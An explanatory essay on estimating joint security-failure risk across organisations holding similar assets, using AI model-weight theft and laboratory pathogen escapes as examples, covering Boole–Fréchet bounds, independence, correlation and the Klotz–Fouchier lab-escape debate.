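# Estimating joint security-failure risk when several organisations hold the same sensitive assets

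## The question and the terms it needs

Several organisations can hold the same kind of dangerous or valuable asset. For example, laboratories keep stocks of the same pathogen, and AI developers store models of similar ability on servers that thieves want to access. Joint security-failure risk is the risk that one, several or all members of such a group lose the asset. An assessor who examines one organisation at a time gets a separate probability for each, and the difficulty is combining these into an estimate for the group.

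Suppose each of five AI developers has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen within a year. (The 10% is illustrative; a real estimate would have to come from expert judgement or incident records.) If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five developers avoid theft is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one theft. The chance that all five lose their weights is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

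Both results assume that one developer's failure doesn't make another's more or less likely. That is unlikely to be true of five companies that buy from the same suppliers and attract the same attackers. If their failures tend to occur together, while each developer's own risk stays at 10%, then 41% is usually too high and one in 100,000 is too low, possibly by several orders of magnitude.

### What the developers hold

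Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. They are worth stealing because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, director of the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, said that training cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (fragments of words). A thief with the weights also escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model to drop its guardrails.

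"The same asset" can mean several things, and the meaning affects which probability matters. Two laboratories with vials of one strain hold identical copies, as do a developer and a cloud company that both store the weights of one model. A thief who has stolen one copy gains almost nothing by stealing the other. The five developers in the example hold close substitutes. Each has trained its own model, so the files differ, but the abilities overlap. How close the substitutes are depends on the use. Two models might be equally useful for writing malicious software while only one helps with a pathogen.

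Some assets are useful only in combination. If one organisation stores an encrypted file and another stores its key, a thief needs to steal both to read the file. Model weights are slightly like this. Nevo noted that a thief may also need the model's exact architecture and cannot always infer it from the weights, though he thought this a small obstacle compared with producing the weights from scratch.

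### What counts as a failure

A 10% chance means little unless the event is defined. In a theft, someone copies the weights without permission and takes the copy out of the owner's control. In a leak, the weights get out through a person with legitimate access or through a mistake such as an open server. A discovered theft is one the owner knows about, and a disclosed theft is one the public knows about too. Suppose a developer's chance of theft is 10%, and it discovers half of all thefts within the year and discloses three in five of those. The chance of a disclosed theft is then 3%, so anyone who calibrates on public reports will be working with 3% rather than 10%.

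A theft can also be discovered in a later year than the one in which it happened. Nevo described the SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers hid a backdoor in a company's software updates and had an estimated 14 months of undetected access to the organisations they chose. If they had stolen weights in the first month, an annual count of discovered thefts would have put the theft in the wrong year. For the five developers, the failure event is therefore an unauthorised copy of the weights leaving the developer's control during the year, by theft or leak, whether or not anyone notices.

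A case from autumn 2026 shows how hard this definition is to apply. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, found on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first bulletin, which 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, dates to 9 October, reported no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November the company disclosed that the intruder had reached datasets, secrets (such as access keys) and incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). There had also been a second intrusion, which Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, traces to a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. Anyone scoring a forecast on 31 October would have recorded no loss of weights, but ten days later would have found it hard to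 decide whether the incomplete weights counted as a loss.

It would have been hard because intruders can access files without copying them. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", which leaves open whether anyone took a copy. 杨 lists the unfinished weights under a heading about data leaking out, but the text beneath refers to unauthorised access. An unfinished model may also be of little use to whoever has it. Fireworks said the intruders belonged to a group that sells stolen access to language models, so the weights may not have been their target.

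Other events fall outside the definition. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* covers a break-in at OpenAI by three researchers in India from Hacktron, a small security firm. They reached private code and did it as security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). This was a worrying security failure, but it involved access to code rather than the loss of weights.

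Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to classify because it copies some of the stronger model's capability without taking its weights. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). If an assessor counts distillation as a failure, four developers have already failed. Otherwise, the 10% covers only one of the routes by which a capability can spread.

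### The public record

Almost no known incidents meet the narrow definition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. News searches in early December 2026 found no confirmed theft from a frontier developer (one that trains the most capable models) in the year since. The Fireworks breach is the closest to an exception, and it involved unfinished weights at a company that hosts models for others.

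One year without a known theft is weak evidence that the risk is low. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of a theft per year, 59% of years would still pass without one. Several such years in a row would be stronger evidence, but the record omits thefts that nobody has discovered or that a company has kept quiet. Bengio and colleagues themselves judged that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

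### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

Every probability in the list needs to cover the same stated period. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year if the risk is constant and the years are independent, so it can't be compared directly with another developer's 10% annual chance.

A developer's marginal probability is its probability of failing over the period, whatever happens to the others. A joint probability is the probability of a combination of outcomes, such as A and B both failing, or A failing and B not. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination. Five developers that each either fail or do not have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, whose probabilities must sum to 1. The five marginals add only five more constraints, which leaves 26 of the 32 probabilities free. Even accurate marginals therefore do not determine the joint distribution.

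A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. For two developers, A and B, the chance that B fails given that A has failed is the probability that both fail divided by the probability that A fails. In both columns below, A and B each have a 10% marginal probability of failure.

| | Independent | Positively dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 1% | 5% |
| Only A fails | 9% | 5% |
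| Only B fails | 9% | 5% |
| Neither fails | 81% | 85% |
| At least one fails | 19% | 15% |
| B fails, given that A has failed | 10% | 50% |

Independence means that learning whether some organisations failed leaves the others' probabilities unchanged. In the left-hand column, learning of a theft at A leaves B's failure probability at 10%, and the probability that both fail is the product of the marginals, 0.1 × 0.1. In the right-hand column, learning of the theft raises B's probability from 10% to 50%. This is positive dependence, meaning that failures tend to occur together, and so do non-failures. Each organisation's marginal probability is the same in both columns, so looking at A alone or B alone cannot show which column applies.

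More than two organisations fail independently only if the product rule holds for every subset of them, not just every pair. For example, three organisations could each have a 50% chance of failing, with four equally likely outcomes: nobody fails, A and B fail, A and C fail, or B and C fail. Any two fail together with probability 25%, as independence requires. But all three never fail together, whereas multiplication would give 12.5%. The example is artificial, but it shows the risk of inferring the probability that all fail from data on pairs.

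In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo did this kind of multiplication for a single company. In the example, a chief executive gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident that each of them would not steal them. Nevo raised 98% to the power of 50, got about 37% (it is nearer 36%), and concluded that there is almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The lesson about restricting access seems right to me regardless, but the figure holds only if the 50 employees decide independently. Nevo listed bribery, extortion and ideology as reasons why an employee might steal the weights, and any of these could influence several colleagues at once. The example also doesn't specify a time period, so it gives no annual risk.

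### Which quantity goes with which harm

Let N be the number of developers that fail in the year. The at-least-one probability is the chance that N is 1 or more, and the all-fail probability is the chance that N is 5. The number of failures is N itself, which has a distribution, though people usually quote only its average. Which of these three to estimate depends on how the harm comes about.

If the harm comes from a dangerous capability reaching people who should not have it, one theft may be enough, so the at-least-one probability is the one to estimate. Weights can be copied like any other file, and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall them once a developer has released them. The same is true of weights that a thief has posted online. Nevo was mainly worried about this kind of harm, and argued that if someone can use a model to do something terrible, it hardly matters that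 its developer has a better one a few months later. How much harm a second theft adds depends on the first thief. If a state steals a model and keeps it secret, the capability has not spread to anyone else, so a criminal group that later steals from another developer adds to the harm.

Other harms grow with each theft. Every robbed developer must pay for an investigation, rebuild systems and notify customers, and an insurer that covers all five would face up to five claims. If each theft costs the same amount, the expected loss is that amount times the expected number of thefts. But costs may rise faster than the number of thefts, for example if only two firms in the country can handle such an investigation and the third victim has to wait. The insurer then needs the probabilities of three, four and five thefts as well as the expected number.

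The all-fail probability matters when safety depends on at least one organisation still having a secure asset. For example, a government might want at least one advanced model that its adversaries have never had the chance to take apart, to rely on for defence. With five such models, four thefts would be bad but tolerable, and the fifth would remove the fallback. The fallback may weaken sooner if the models are close substitutes. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, and they could presumably use a stolen model in the same way. The all-fail probability also matters for assets that are useful only together, such as a key split into five parts that a thief must collect in full. If any three parts are enough to rebuild the key, the quantity to estimate is instead the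 probability that N is 3 or more.

### The expected number of failures

The five marginals fully determine only one of these quantities, the average number of failures. Let X₁ equal 1 if the first developer fails and 0 otherwise, and define X₂ to X₅ in the same way for the other developers. The number of failures is then N = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅. The average of each X is that developer's marginal probability, since 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the average number of failures is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

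That argument does not assume independence. The average can also be computed by multiplying the probability of each of the 32 combinations by its number of failures and adding the results. A combination in which A, B and D fail is then counted three times, once for each developer. The amounts counted for A add up to the probability of all the combinations in which A fails, which is A's marginal of 10%, however those combinations overlap with the other developers' failures. In the two-developer table, the expected number of failures is 0.2 whether the probability that both fail is 1% (2 × 1% + 9% + 9%) or 5% (2 × 5% + 5% + 5%). The marginals don't have to be equal either. Developers at 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 20% also have 0.5 expected failures in total.

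The 0.5 is the average number of thefts a year, which doesn't determine the chance that at least one developer fails in a given year. If exactly one developer loses its weights every second year, that chance is 50%. If nothing happens for nine years and all five lose their weights in the tenth, the average is still 0.5, but the chance is 10%.

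## What the separate probabilities can establish by themselves

Those two patterns, one theft every second year and five thefts every tenth year, are the extremes. The probability that at least one of the five developers suffers a theft in a given year must therefore lie between 10% and 50%, and the probability that all five do must lie between 0% and 10%. An assessor can state these ranges without knowing anything about the dependence between the thefts.

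### Bounds that hold under any dependence

In any year when developer A fails, at least one developer fails, so the probability of at least one failure in a year can't be smaller than A's own probability of failing. The same is true of B to E, so the probability of at least one failure can't be smaller than the largest of the five separate probabilities.

The upper limit comes from the expected number of failures. That average counts a year with three thefts three times, whereas the at-least-one probability counts it once. So the at-least-one probability can't exceed the expected number of failures, which is the sum of the marginals, and it can't exceed 1 either. For n organisations with marginals p₁ to pₙ:

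max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The all-fail probability can't exceed the smallest marginal, because A fails in every year in which all of them fail. For the lower limit, apply the sum rule to the non-failures. Organisation i avoids failure with probability 1 − pᵢ, so the chance that at least one avoids it is no more than the sum of these, which is n minus the sum of the marginals. All of them fail in the remaining cases:

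max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

This lower limit is above zero only when the organisations' separate failure probabilities are very high. For five organisations, the average must exceed 80%. If each has a 90% probability of failure, the probability that all five fail together is at least 50%.

Mathematicians call these the Boole–Fréchet bounds, after George Boole's 1854 book and a 1935 paper by Maurice Fréchet. They are still used, and an application to software reliability partly prompted *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (2025). The marginals alone cannot give tighter bounds, because each limit holds exactly for some joint distribution with those marginals. *Inference, Sampling, and Learning in Copula Cumulative Distribution Networks* (2013) makes this point about the lower limit on the probability that all fail. Unequal marginals can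 narrow the ranges a little. If five developers have failure probabilities of 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 20%, the probability that at least one fails is between 20% and 50%, and the probability that all fail is between 0% and 2%.

The same idea gives bounds on any other quantity. The analyst treats the probabilities of the 32 combinations as unknowns, requires them to sum to 1 and reproduce the five marginals, and finds the largest and smallest values the quantity can then take. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends a version of this when an analyst can't defend any particular model of dependence.

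Knowing more than the separate probabilities narrows the ranges, though sometimes by less than one would hope. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) covers the case where every pair of failures is independent. If five developers each have a 10% yearly chance of failing, any given two fail together in 1% of years, so all five fail together in at most 1%. They reach that limit if all five fail in 1% of years, exactly one fails in 45% and none fails in 54%. The probability that all five fail is then a thousand times what multiplying the five separate probabilities gives.

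### The formula under independence

If A and B fail independently, they also avoid failure independently. The chance that neither fails is 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂, which equals (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Extending this to n organisations gives the chance that nobody fails, and subtracting that from 1 gives the at-least-one probability:

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For the five developers, this gives the same 41.0% chance of at least one failure as before. The chance that exactly one fails is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 32.8%, since any of the five could be the one that fails. That leaves an 8.1% chance that two or more fail.

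| Failures among five developers at 10% | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 41.0% | 50% |
| Two or more | 0% | 8.1% | 25% |
| Three or more | 0% | 0.86% | 16.7% |
| All five | 0% | 0.001% | 10% |

The highest values in the middle rows also follow from the expected number of failures. If thefts only came in pairs, an average of 0.5 thefts a year would mean two thefts in 25% of years. If they only came in threes, the same average would mean three thefts in 16.7% of years.

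If failures are independent, the probability of at least one theft is near the top of its possible range, and the probability that every organisation fails is almost at the bottom. With five organisations at 10% each, an assessor who wrongly assumes independence can therefore underestimate the chance of at least one theft by at most 9 percentage points, but can underestimate the chance of all five by a factor of 10,000. When the individual probabilities are small, independence puts the chance of at least one theft even closer to its maximum. Ten organisations at 0.1% each give 0.996% under independence, against a maximum of 1%.

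### The dispute over escaped viruses

Lynn Klotz, a senior science fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, used this formula in a dispute with the virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Klotz feared that a worker would catch such a virus without anyone noticing, carry it home and start a pandemic. Klotz therefore defined the failure event as an undetected or unreported laboratory-acquired infection and treated it as an escape.

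Klotz and Sylvester (2014) made the first estimate, in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded four such infections between 2004 and 2010 in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. An average of 292 laboratories were registered over those seven years, which gives a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year (4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years). Klotz and Sylvester thought this rate was too low because the 292 included laboratories at levels 2 and 4. At 0.2%, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape.

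Fouchier thought these records were a poor guide to his own laboratory. None of the infections involved a virus, so in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) he started from a rate of less than one infection in 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten to account for airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and other precautions. He then multiplied by 0.35, because flu vaccines prevent about 65% of infections, and by 0.2, because prompt treatment with an antiviral drug prevents about 80%. The result was less than one in 10 million per person per year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so he expected less than one infection in a million years.

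Klotz responded in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015) that a single laboratory was the wrong unit. For n laboratories working for y years, each with an annual escape probability P1, he gave the chance of at least one escape as:

E = 1 − (1 − P1)ⁿʸ

With P1 at 0.2%, one laboratory has a 2% chance over ten years, and 30 laboratories together have a 45% chance. Klotz got 30 by doubling the 15 laboratories then subject to a US funding pause, guessing that many others worldwide did similar work. If P1 is ten times lower, which is his guess for a laboratory with rigorous safety practices, the chance for the 30 laboratories falls to 5.8%. With Fouchier's P1 of one in a million, it is 0.03%.

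Klotz considered even 0.03% too high. If one escape in ten led to a pandemic and a pandemic killed 140 million people, the expected toll was 0.0003 × 0.1 × 140 million, or 4,200 deaths. This part of his argument hardly relies on the assumption that escapes are independent, because the expected number of escapes is 300 × P1 whether or not they are independent, and at such a low P1 that number is almost the same as E.

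In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier disputed the inputs. He said that, to his knowledge, "just over a handful" of laboratories had done this work, all with rigorous precautions. He estimated the chance of an infected worker passing on the virus at about one in 100,000, compared with Klotz's 10%. He also conceded that his factor of ten was an assumption that needed more analysis, and that vaccines were not readily available for some of the strains.

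In May 2015 Klotz sent a US biosecurity advisory board a *Detailed response to Fouchier's criticism of my mBio comments*. He agreed that the escape probability was "the key challenge in this debate". He wrote that he and Fouchier disagreed about the number of laboratories because he was counting work on SARS-like viruses as well as influenza. He also derived his formula by raising 1 − P1 to the power y for one laboratory and then to the power n for all of them, but did not mention independence in the derivation.

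Klotz returned to the question with newer data in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, a manuscript whose main result he published in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019). He searched the scientific literature and found 14 institutions doing the most worrying flu research. US records on especially dangerous pathogens gave a P1 of 0.246%, or 0.344% if he included doubtful cases, which meant a 16% to 21% chance of at least one escape in five years. Incident reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave a P1 of 1.6% to 2.8%, which raised that chance to 68% to 87%. Klotz could not explain the gap and based his main conclusions on the lower figures.

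### Dependence inside P1

Multiplication had already produced a disputed risk estimate for a single laboratory. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called Fouchier's factor of ten arbitrary. They pointed out that many workers in the CDC records had already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so discounting for these again counted their benefit twice. They also objected that several of his safeguards, including the antiviral and the quarantine of exposed workers, work only if someone notices the exposure.

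This last objection could change the estimate considerably. Fouchier used a factor of 0.2 for the drug and, in estimating whether an infection would spread, 0.01 for quarantine. Together they cut the risk to 0.002 of what it would otherwise be. If, for illustration, workers failed to notice one exposure in ten and neither safeguard had any effect in those cases, the combined factor would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.002, or about 0.1, which is 50 times larger.

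Official risk assessments have had similar problems. Klotz and Sylvester describe two estimates by the US Department of Homeland Security for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. The first put the chance of an infection from a release at nearly 70% over 50 years, and the revised estimate put the chance of a release at 0.11%. A National Research Council committee rejected the lower figure, partly for "inappropriate treatment of dependencies, uncertainties, and sensitivities".

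### Testing the formula premise by premise

Klotz's formula gives every laboratory the same P1, which is false but barely changes the result. If three of the 30 laboratories had a 2% annual risk and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.2%, and the chance of at least one escape in ten years would be 45.5% instead of 45.2%. The average matters much more. The recorded infections came mostly from bacteria such as *Brucella*, so using them to estimate the risk for flu requires an argument that the pathogen makes little difference. Klotz argued that human error caused 67% to 79% of reported incidents, depending on the data, and that such error is mostly unrelated to the pathogen or the biosafety level. Fouchier's case depends on the opposite view, that his cabinets and procedures make a large difference.

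The number of laboratories is harder to defend. Klotz and Sylvester assumed ten, and Klotz assumed 30 a year later. Klotz (2016), in *A Role for the BWC in Oversight of Lab-created Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, put the number at perhaps more than 35, and in 2019 he gave a minimum of 14. These counts cover different kinds of research, so they don't show a trend. Counting every level-3 laboratory would give a far larger number. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, reported 1,362 in the United States alone in 2008 and no official worldwide figure.

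The formula still works if the number of laboratories changes, because it uses only the total of laboratory-years. If the field grew steadily from ten laboratories to 30 over the decade, there would be 200 laboratory-years instead of 300, and the chance would be 33%. If the number is uncertain, using its average overstates the chance. For example, if ten and 50 laboratories are equally likely, the average is 30, but averaging the two results gives 41%, not the 45% calculated for 30 laboratories. Uncertainty about P1 has a similar effect, because P1 also applies to every laboratory at once.

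The assumption that laboratories are independent got the least attention, though Lipsitch and Inglesby described three incidents at the CDC in which staff moved dangerous material out of containment, believing it harmless or not knowing that it contained a deadly flu virus. In such cases an error in one laboratory endangers workers in another, whatever precautions the first one takes. If such links make escapes tend to coincide but leave each laboratory's own risk unchanged, 45% is usually too high.

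A related problem is that Klotz counted infections rather than incidents. His 0.246% is ten infections divided by 4,067 institution-years, but the ten infections came from seven incidents, one of which infected three people. The formula needs the chance that an institution has at least one escape in a year, so three infections from one accident should count once. Using seven instead of ten lowers P1 to 0.17% and the five-year figure for 14 institutions from 16% to 11%.

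### Independence between years

Raising 1 − P1 to the power y assumes that the risk in each year is independent of the other years, as does converting 10% over five years into 2.1% a year. That assumption is wrong if a laboratory has a lasting weakness. Suppose one laboratory in 100 has a sterilising procedure that doesn't work, which gives it a 20% chance of an escape every year, while the other 99 have no risk. Nobody knows which laboratory has the flaw. A laboratory picked at random then has a 0.2% chance of an escape in any given year, which is Klotz's figure.

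But the years are no longer independent. If the laboratory has an escape in its first year, it must have the flaw, and its risk in the second year is 20%. If it goes nine years without one, it probably has no flaw, and its risk in the tenth year is about 0.03%. Its chance of at least one escape over ten years is 1% × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 0.9%, compared with 2% under the formula that assumes independence. For 30 laboratories whose flaws are unrelated, the chance of at least one escape falls from 45% to 24%, although the average risk per laboratory per year is still 0.2%.

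Weaknesses of this kind occur. Klotz's 2019 article describes a US Defense Department laboratory that sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years, believing that it had killed the bacteria. The failures in those years were hardly independent of one another. Klotz's 16% figure excludes releases of this type because nobody routinely collected data on them.

Multiplying over years is still correct if each factor is the chance of getting through that year without a failure, given none in earlier years. In the example, the annual risk used would start at 0.2% and fall to 0.03% by the tenth year. Klotz's P1 is instead an average over laboratories regardless of their records. For AI developers, the equivalent mistake would be to compound a 10% annual risk over ten years, which gives 65%, when much of the 10% reflects doubt about whether a developer has a permanent weakness in its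 security.

### How much of the dispute was about the combination

Fouchier's objection to multiplying by 300 (30 laboratories over ten years) was about the number of laboratories and their safety standards. If "just over a handful" means six laboratories, Klotz's own P1 gives a probability of 11% over ten years instead of 45%. That difference is small compared with their disagreement about P1, where their figures differ by a factor of 2,000.

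The Boole–Fréchet bounds show that no assumption about dependence could have answered the question. The table applies them to 300 laboratory-years and allows any dependence between laboratories and between years.

| P1 per laboratory-year | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (CDC records) | 0.2% | 45% | 60% |
| 0.02% (Klotz's guess for rigorous safety) | 0.02% | 5.8% | 6% |
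| 0.0001% (Fouchier) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Even the lowest value for the CDC figure is above the highest value for Fouchier's, although the lowest values are unrealistic as forecasts because they require every escape to happen in all 300 laboratory-years or in none. Dependence can't explain the difference between the two sets of 2019 figures either. With a P1 of 0.246%, 70 institution-years can't give more than 17% under any dependence, so only a different P1 could produce the 68% or more that Klotz got from the NIH reports.

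Better data on P1 would have helped more than a better formula, but the available data were limited. They showed no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. By the usual rule, which Lipsitch and Inglesby applied, that record is compatible with any rate up to 3 divided by 2,044, or 0.15% a year, which is close to the 0.2% that Fouchier was disputing.

How the separate probabilities were combined would have mattered far more if the two sides had been arguing about the probability that every organisation fails. Everyone could agree that each of the five developers has a 10% chance of losing its model and still put the chance of losing all five anywhere from zero to 10%.

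## What correlation does to the joint estimate

To narrow that range, an assessor has to specify how strongly the failures are associated. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which lies between −1 and 1 and is zero for independent events. It suits quantities such as height and weight better than rare yes-or-no events, and with more than two organisations, pairwise correlations still allow a wide range of joint estimates.

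### Correlation between two yes-or-no events

Suppose A fails with probability p₁ and B with probability p₂. The correlation compares the probability that both fail with the product p₁p₂, which independence would give, and divides the difference by a scale factor:

ρ = (P(both fail) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In the earlier example, two developers each fail in 10% of years and both fail in 5% of years. The difference is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 and the scale factor is 0.09, so the correlation is 0.04 / 0.09, or about 0.44.

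The probability that both organisations fail can't exceed the smaller of their individual probabilities, which limits how high the correlation can be. If A has a 2% chance of failing in a year and B has a 20% chance, the most they can overlap is for B to fail every time A does, so that both fail in 2% of years. Under independence, both would fail in 0.4% of years. The difference is 0.02 − 0.004 = 0.016, and dividing it by the scale factor of 0.056 gives a correlation of only 0.29. That figure alone would probably suggest a weak link, even though A never fails without B.

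*Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) proves the general formula for this ceiling and for the matching floor. For two developers at 10%, the lowest possible correlation is −0.11. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) shows that the correlation can reach 1 only if the two probabilities are equal, and −1 only if they add up to 1. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) calls the limited range "a known deficiency" of the coefficient.

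A second difficulty is that the same correlation affects the joint estimate differently for common and rare failures. The table shows two organisations with equal marginal failure probabilities and a correlation of 0.1.

| Marginal probability of each | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, at correlation 0.1 | Ratio | B fails, given that A has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 | 19% |
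| 1% | 0.01% | 0.109% | 10.9 | 10.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 101 | 10.1% |

A seemingly negligible correlation of 0.1 can therefore make the probability of a double failure a hundred times higher than the product of the individual probabilities. Rounding that correlation down to zero causes a small error in the top row but a very large one in the bottom row.

The conditional probability in the last column is easier to interpret. An assessor can ask an expert, "If you learned that A had lost its weights this year, what chance would you give B of losing its own in the same year?" Multiplying the answer by A's marginal probability gives the probability that both fail. Because the question is about what can be inferred from A's failure, the expert should count every reason for raising B's figure, including evidence of a strong attacker as well as any damage A's failure might do to B.

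When the marginals differ, the conditional probability depends on which organisation is assumed to have failed. In the example with 2% and 20%, B is certain to fail if A has failed, but A has a 10% chance of failing if B has. Both answers must imply the same probability of a double failure (2% × 100% = 20% × 10%), so the assessor can use them to check an expert's consistency.

### Two opposite effects

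For two organisations with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that neither fails is 1 − p₁ − p₂ + P(both fail). If p₁ and p₂ stay fixed, every percentage point added to the probability that both fail also adds a point to the probability that neither does. That is why, in the earlier example, the probability of at least one failure was four points lower for the positively dependent pair than for the independent pair.

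For any number of organisations, the result has two parts:

- If P(none fail) ≥ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the independence formula overstates the at-least-one probability, or gets it exactly right.
- If P(all fail) ≥ p₁p₂…pₙ, the independence formula understates the all-fail probability, or gets it exactly right.

Each part follows directly from its condition, so the question is whether a particular group meets the conditions. The conditions are equivalent for two organisations, where any positive correlation satisfies both, but for three or more, one can hold without the other.

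Reliability engineers use a stronger property, association, that guarantees both. The organisations' failures are associated if there is never a negative correlation between two scores that can only rise or stay the same when another organisation fails. Examples of such scores are the number of failures and whether A and B have both failed. In a University of Oslo lecture on machine reliability, Huseby and Dahl show that wrongly assuming independence between associated components makes a series system, which works only if every component works, look less reliable than it is, and a parallel system, which works as long as one component does, look more reliable than it is. A group of developers resembles the series system if one theft is enough to cause the harm, and the parallel system if one secure model is enough to prevent it.

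Association is a reasonable assumption if the developers are linked only by something that raises or lowers all their risks together, such as the strength of the attackers. It is a poor assumption if the main threat is a single group with only enough staff for one operation a year, because a theft at A would then make a theft at B less likely that year. In that case, both effects could reverse.

### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

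An assessor who estimates a positive correlation for every pair of developers can't conclude from this that 41% is too high. For example, three organisations that each have a 50% chance of failing could follow either of two patterns, each with four equally likely outcomes. In the even pattern, which appeared earlier, either nobody fails or exactly two do. In the odd pattern, A fails alone, B fails alone, C fails alone, or all three fail.

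| | Even pattern | Full independence | Odd pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any given pair fails together | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| At least one fails | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
| All three fail | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Every pair is independent in all three columns, so its correlation is zero. The other two rows differ because the chance of at least one failure among three organisations is the sum of the marginals, minus the sum of the three pair probabilities, plus the chance that all three fail. Data on pairs do not determine that last term. If the marginals and pair probabilities stay fixed, a higher chance that all three fail raises the chance of at least one failure, whereas with two organisations and fixed marginals, a higher chance that both fail lowers it.

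The problem remains when correlations are slightly positive. Suppose the odd pattern applies with 90% probability, and otherwise a coin toss decides whether all three fail or none do. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.1, but the chance of at least one failure is 95%, compared with 87.5% under independence. If the even pattern applies with 90% probability instead, the correlations are the same, but the chance that all three fail is 5%, compared with 12.5% under independence.

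The same thing can happen with five developers at 10%. Each row of the table keeps all five marginals at 10%.

| What happens | Correlation of every pair | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0 | 41.0% | 0.001% |
| One fails in 45% of years, all five in 1% | 0 | 46% | 1% |
| One fails in 40.5% of years, all five in 1.9% | 0.1 | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| One fails in 12% of years, two in 19% | 0.1 | 31% | 0% |
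| Four fail in 12.5% of years | 0.72 | 12.5% | 0% |
| All five fail in 10% of years | 1 | 10% | 10% |

If every pair of developers is independent, the at-least-one probability can be at most 46%, which matches the formula in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*. Positive correlation lowers that limit. Adding the years in which A fails to the years in which each other developer fails without A counts every year with a failure at least once. So if every pair fails together with probability q, the at-least-one probability can't exceed 10% + 4 × (10% − q). This limit drops below 41.0% once q passes 2.26%, a correlation of about 0.14. So if learning of a theft at one developer would raise the estimate for any other from 10% to at least 23%, the independence formula overstates the at-least-one probability, however often three or more developers fail together.

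Correlations between pairs do not determine the all-fail probability. In the row where four developers fail together, a theft from one developer raises every other developer's chance of theft to 75%, yet one developer always escapes. This pattern could arise from an attack that works on every developer that uses a particular product, if a different developer happened to be without it each time.

An assessor can also enter a table of correlations that no joint distribution could produce. For example, if A and B always fail together, and so do B and C, then A and C must too, so a low correlation between A and C is impossible. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* notes that checking whether a set of pair probabilities is possible becomes computationally very hard as the number of events grows, though it is easy for five developers. Even when the table is possible, calculating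 the probability that all the developers fail requires a further assumption, such as a common-cause formula or a copula.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Security failures are too rare to show these effects in data, but software faults are common enough. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The protection depends on the versions rarely failing on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

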